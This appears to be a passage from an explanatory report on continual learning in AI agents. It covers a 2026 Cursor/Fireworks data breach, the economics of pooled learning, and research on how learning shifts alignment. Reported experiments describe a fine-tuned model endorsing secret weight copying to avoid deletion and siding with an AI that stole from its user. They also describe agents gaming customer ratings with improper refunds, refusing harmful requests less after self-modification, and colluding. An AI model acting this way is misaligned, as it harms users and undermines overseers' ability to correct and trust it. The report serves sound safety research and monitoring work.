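An agent that learns from work has to keep records of that work, and other people may want them. In autumn 2026 an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for others. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker then copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training. Some records contained passwords or similar credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's internal tools.

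Later the attacker placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The theft of session records affected fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and it didn't expose the prompts or code of those who had. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers also used Fireworks to read chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for shared documents.

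Only a small share of users lost data, but the incident gives customers a concrete reason to refuse to share theirs. Each customer that turns on Privacy Mode protects its code but leaves Cursor with less to learn from. Customers with the most valuable work, such as banks and law firms, also tend to have the most confidential information, so the data developers can use may come disproportionately from less sensitive work.

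Companies also worry about their competitors. Choi and Guestrin compare a single central AI to "a single consultant who also advises every competitor". If the invoice agent's developer pooled lessons from all its customers, they wouldn't mind the shared model learning that a supplier swaps two labels, but they would strongly object to it learning what discount each of them gets from that supplier.

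Noeri lets customers keep ownership of their data and the models they build, and Engram's separate adapters would keep one team's knowledge away from another's. Both arrangements give up some of the benefit Patel expects from many copies pooling their experience. Developers could limit sharing to general lessons, but someone would have to decide which lessons are general, and a mistake could reveal a customer's prices.

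### When the next copy has little to add

If pooling follows the power law that Patel suggests, with the illustrative exponent of 0.1, pooling across a thousand copies would halve the error of a single copy, and halving it again would take a million copies. A developer with a thousand customers would be much better off than one with ten, but a developer with a million would be only slightly ahead of one with half a million.

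This matters for the third step of the economic argument, that developers who offer learning win customers. If the largest developer learned much faster than its rivals, it could keep its lead and would have a strong reason to invest. Patel doubts the lead would last, because earlier, seemingly self-reinforcing advantages, such as having the most chat users, have not stopped rivals from catching up within months.

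Diminishing returns may matter less in jobs where rare cases are important. The millionth agent in medicine or AI research might still see a case new to all the others, whereas one in consulting may not. The last few percent of a job can also be worth more than the rest, because a company can't replace the employee until the agent handles the rare cases too. And experience costs a developer almost nothing when its agents are already at work, so even small lessons can be worth collecting if they are cheap to extract.

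Learning about one customer gives developers a reason to invest that doesn't depend on pooling. An agent that has spent two years in an accounts department would be costly to replace, even if every rival had equally good methods, because a new agent would have to start again. The effect would be strongest if the lessons were stored in weights that only the developer could run, since notes are easy to move to another agent.

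### What customers have received so far

The money has produced some improvement, though much less than an employee gains in six months. Cursor's gain of a few percent is the best documented. Choi has described another, from work with a microbiology and immunology team at Stanford that wanted a cheaper way to use OpenAI's models. Choi and Guestrin trained a small model to use OpenAI's older models, and the combination did better than GPT-5 on the team's projects. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one laboratory, and a customer in late 2026 could buy a much stronger model than GPT-5.

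Biderman expects this to keep happening. Specialised learning can give a company a capability three to six months before general models have it. That lead could still be worth paying for if the learning is cheap enough to repeat every few months. It would last longer for private knowledge, such as which colleague handles a certain kind of problem, because no general model will train on that.

Jessy Lin, a founder of Engram, acknowledges that everybody is still waiting for the first convincing AI intern that improves when taught, and that careful work on the context window has not produced one. Biderman, another founder, says that someone who quit their job to improve a model for their own use, with only instructions and skill files, would do better to wait for the next version. Companies whose work is not especially unusual may decide to wait for the same reason.

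## Does learning on the job change what a system aims at?

A company that lets an agent learn on the job may change it in ways the company didn't intend. Some of these changes could affect the agent's alignment, which is how well its aims match what its developers and users want. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd argues that learning new facts can weaken alignment even if the values the agent acquired in training stay the same.

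### The same values, applied differently

Herd gives the example of an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. During a task, the agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and it saves this conclusion in its memory. The three values stay the same, but the agent now applies them very differently. It might hesitate to delete an old AI system for the same reason it would hesitate to hurt a user. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

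Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate lessons of this kind, which they would want to block, from useful ones. People remember a conclusion because it affects what they do, so almost any lesson worth keeping changes behaviour. Most lessons, such as a note about which folder reports go in, only help an agent reach its existing goals, but others also change how it understands those goals. If the invoice agent notices that the clerk has approved every invoice under $200, it has learned something true that could save time, but it also has a reason to stop checking small invoices. A filter that looked for statements about values would let that lesson through.

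An agent might also reflect on its beliefs and values and try to make them fit together. Herd calls this "value crystallization" and thinks it could make alignment better or worse. The result might depend heavily on where the agent started and on what it happened to consider first.

Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, explain why a working agent might reflect in this way. Helpfulness and honesty sometimes conflict, so the agent has to rank them, and with a lasting memory it can turn a ranking into a permanent rule. As its values become more coherent, the agent might extend its concern to animals, which many people would welcome. It might also reduce its values to a single principle, such as ending all suffering, that seems to justify mass murder. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree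 with them about whether agents will reflect on their goals.

### Teaching a model that AIs are people

In 2025 Herd had only anecdotes, such as chats in which a model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but he suggested that researchers could already run experiments. *learning new facts can change llm behaviour* (Juggins, 2026) came close to testing Herd's example. Juggins invented a research consortium that declares certain advanced AI systems moral persons in 2027, generated 6,903 documents about it, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on them.

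The model readily accepted the claim. Juggins then asked it 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user and said it deserved the money for degrading, unpaid work. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the fine-tuned model did in 38% of its answers. Putting a summary of the invented report in the original model's prompt had a much larger effect than fine-tuning.

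Results from longer conversations were more mixed. When another model interviewed it about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person, although the invented report covered only other systems. In one conversation it approved of secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion, though it considered disabling a shutdown illegitimate. But in five workplace scenarios, including one where it had to divide resources between a human and an AI, it behaved much like the original model. A sixth scenario was hard to interpret because the model kept inventing tool results.

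The model seemed to need a cue before the new belief affected its answers. It told one user that deleting an annoying language model was generally fine, but after the user called that language model a "long-horizon agent", a term from the invented report, it began to consider whether deletion was like ending a person's life. Each scenario was run only about five times, so the study could have missed smaller effects. The study supports Herd's claim that a new belief can change how a model behaves, but the behavior changed mostly in conversations about the belief itself.

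*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) tested 1,320 texts and found that a model can apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. Developers therefore can't assume that what a system learns on one task will affect only that task.

Juggins also points out that behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model had come to value AI welfare more, or still valued persons as before but now counted AIs as persons. The same doubt applies to most experiments on this subject.

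### Four routes to worse behaviour

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for harmful changes in agents that improve themselves by modifying their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which the scaffold calls its models).

To test the effect of changing a model's weights, Shao and colleagues examined models that had practised with Absolute Zero. All of them gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests afterwards, although their practice problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two of these models, tested every ten training steps, safety declined gradually. These were base models, which have had little training in refusing requests. But a Llama model with 70 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions, also became less safe after practising on tasks it had generated. A likely explanation, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative,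 is that a model can forget its safety training like anything else stored in its weights.

For memory, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems and saved the strategies it learned, while its weights stayed the same. For workflow, an automatic search redesigned a programming agent to improve its test scores. The resulting agent wrote three solutions and tended to pick the most detailed one, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous. The table shows the percentage of requests for harmful code that each agent refused or carried out. The last column shows the results after Shao and colleagues added a short caution to the prompt, such as an instruction to treat memories only as references.

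| Change and result | Before | After | With a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: carried out | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: carried out | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The results for tools are weaker evidence about aims. Eight models each made a tool for one task and could then reuse it in a riskier one. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behaviour. This is a serious security problem, but it could come from careless programming rather than a change in aims.

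A simulated customer-service agent comes closer to a change of aims. Its behavior was stable for about 50 rounds, then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score had fallen sharply. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past successes pointed to the wrong action. Seven leading models chose actions that harmed the customer or the business in 71.8% of these cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. The cases were designed to mislead, so they show how easily a bad pattern can change an agent's choices but not how often such patterns arise in practice.

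### Experience against training

Rewarded experience can also undo a habit that a developer trained on purpose. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a small Qwen model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. They then added easy problems to its context on which skipping the tool had earned a higher reward, because tool use carried a penalty. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, lower than in a model without the special training. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The model may still have aimed for correct answers and wrongly inferred that it no longer needed the tool, which is the kind of change Herd describes.

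In another experiment, eight agents decided whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them took part. When four were enough, training had reduced the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but it rose again over three rounds as the agents saw others profit. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding.

Ordinary memories can cause trouble even when nothing rewards bad behaviour. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, froze an agent's memory after $\ell$ routine tasks and gave it a fixed set $T$ of requests. They measured

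$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T} U(x,\ell)$$

where $U(x,\ell)$ is 1 if the agent gives an unsafe answer to request $x$, the same agent without memory gives a safe one, and the unsafe content comes from the memory. Otherwise it is 0. The comparison is necessary because requests can get riskier over time. In emails from the energy company Enron, violations rose even for an agent without memory, as the company approached collapse and its emails became more sensitive.

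On requests chosen because they tended to cause problems, $q$ reached 0.3 to 0.5 for memory systems that searched widely through past material. It often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a system that kept only recent material. Most of these failures were leaks, such as putting one patient's details in a reply to another, or outdated facts. They don't suggest that the agent's aims had changed. In a separate test, agents with access to a programmer's computer exposed passwords more often as harmless notes accumulated. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase.

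Stored preferences are closer to aims. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of users who were, for example, impatient or careful with money. The agents then chose worse tool settings in situations where those preferences shouldn't have mattered. This happened at rates of 38% to 83% across eight models, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers refined their scenarios to bring out the effect, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Still, an invoice agent that learned its clerk was always in a hurry might skip a fraud check the clerk would have wanted.

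### A test of a system that no longer exists

Learning on the job makes safety testing harder. On a panel at Davos in January 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that once a system has changed enough, its earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Yejin Choi said on the same panel that students of machine learning are taught to keep training and testing apart, and that mixing them is "almost a sin", but she wants AI to learn during use, as babies do from birth. The publication Transformer attributes Bengio's warning to Choi, but the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) attributes it to Bengio.

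Choi hoped that if an AI were taught human norms from the start, everything it learned later would build on them. Bengio objected that a system can understand human values and still pursue something slightly different. Choi replied that AI should balance many goals, as people do, and consult humans when the right choice is unclear.

Repeating the tests after every update would be slow and very expensive. If a full set of safety tests took a week, a model updated every five hours, as Composer can be, would be more than 30 versions ahead when the results arrived. If a thousand customers had separate adapters, each adapter would need its own set of tests. Chan (2026) adds in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model might adapt to tests it encounters repeatedly. A developer could instead test a model with an artificial memory before release, but Subramani and colleagues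 think months of connected experience would be hard to imitate.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing how a system changes. Evaluators would run copies of the system through long simulated deployments, regularly pausing their learning to test them. They would use the results to train a monitor to forecast how a copy in real use is likely to change. The forecasts could fail if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, or if a system settles into a pattern that never appeared in the simulations. For example, the refund agent would have passed a test that stopped at round 40.

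### Reading, testing and reversing updates

Notes are easier to supervise than weights, because someone can find and delete a sentence saying that small invoices need no checks. *DriftGuard* (2026) traces bad actions to their source by neutralising one memory, rerunning the task and comparing what the agent does. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught at least 97% of the violations in two simulated offices, though it also raised many false alarms.

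Readable notes are only a partial safeguard. A reviewer may not see the danger in a true statement about small invoices. In Juggins's questions about the bitcoin theft, text in the prompt shifted the model more than training did. Notes are also easy to copy, so one agent's bad conclusion can spread to others that share its files. Subramani and colleagues nevertheless prefer text, and *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series, recommends research to make text-based learning more competitive. It also recommends training a model's character so firmly that later learning can't easily override it.

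When learning changes a model's weights, the most practical solution is to update them in batches, so that testers still have a fixed model to examine. A developer could let a system learn freely inside the company and release tested snapshots. Customers would have to wait for the benefit of what the system learned, and the company's own staff would still be working with the untested version.

Developers can also make updates conditional. Subramani and colleagues suggest withholding an update until a monitor has approved the behaviour it came from, and Pacchiardi and colleagues propose automatic mechanisms that pause or reverse learning. EvoHeir tests new weights before adopting them, and that test could include harmful requests as well as mathematics. Reversing an update can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending a payment, but it is more reliable than repairing the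 model afterwards. When Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Learning could also improve alignment, because an agent can learn what its users want from some corrections. After a clerk explains that even a $50 invoice needs a purchase order, the agent better understands what the company wants. Subramani and colleagues expect such corrections to be faster and possibly more robust than rewriting the agent's instructions, but they aren't sure that a method that works for skills will work equally well for aims. The experiments by Dabas and colleagues suggest that it could fail if an agent learns a preference correctly but then applies it too widely.

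### Has the concern delayed anything?

There seems to be no documented case of a developer delaying or withholding a learning system because its aims might change. Chan says the lack of suitable tests "could be an impediment to deployment", and Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public systems whose weights can change without limit, but both are forecasts. Keeping weights frozen isn't clear evidence of such a delay, because cost and forgetting would discourage constant updates anyway. Cursor and OpenAI have released systems that learn from use.

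Companies' safety documents contain little evidence that the concern has affected their decisions. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) found that only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the danger of bad aims spreading while a model is in use. The documents for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.5 did not.
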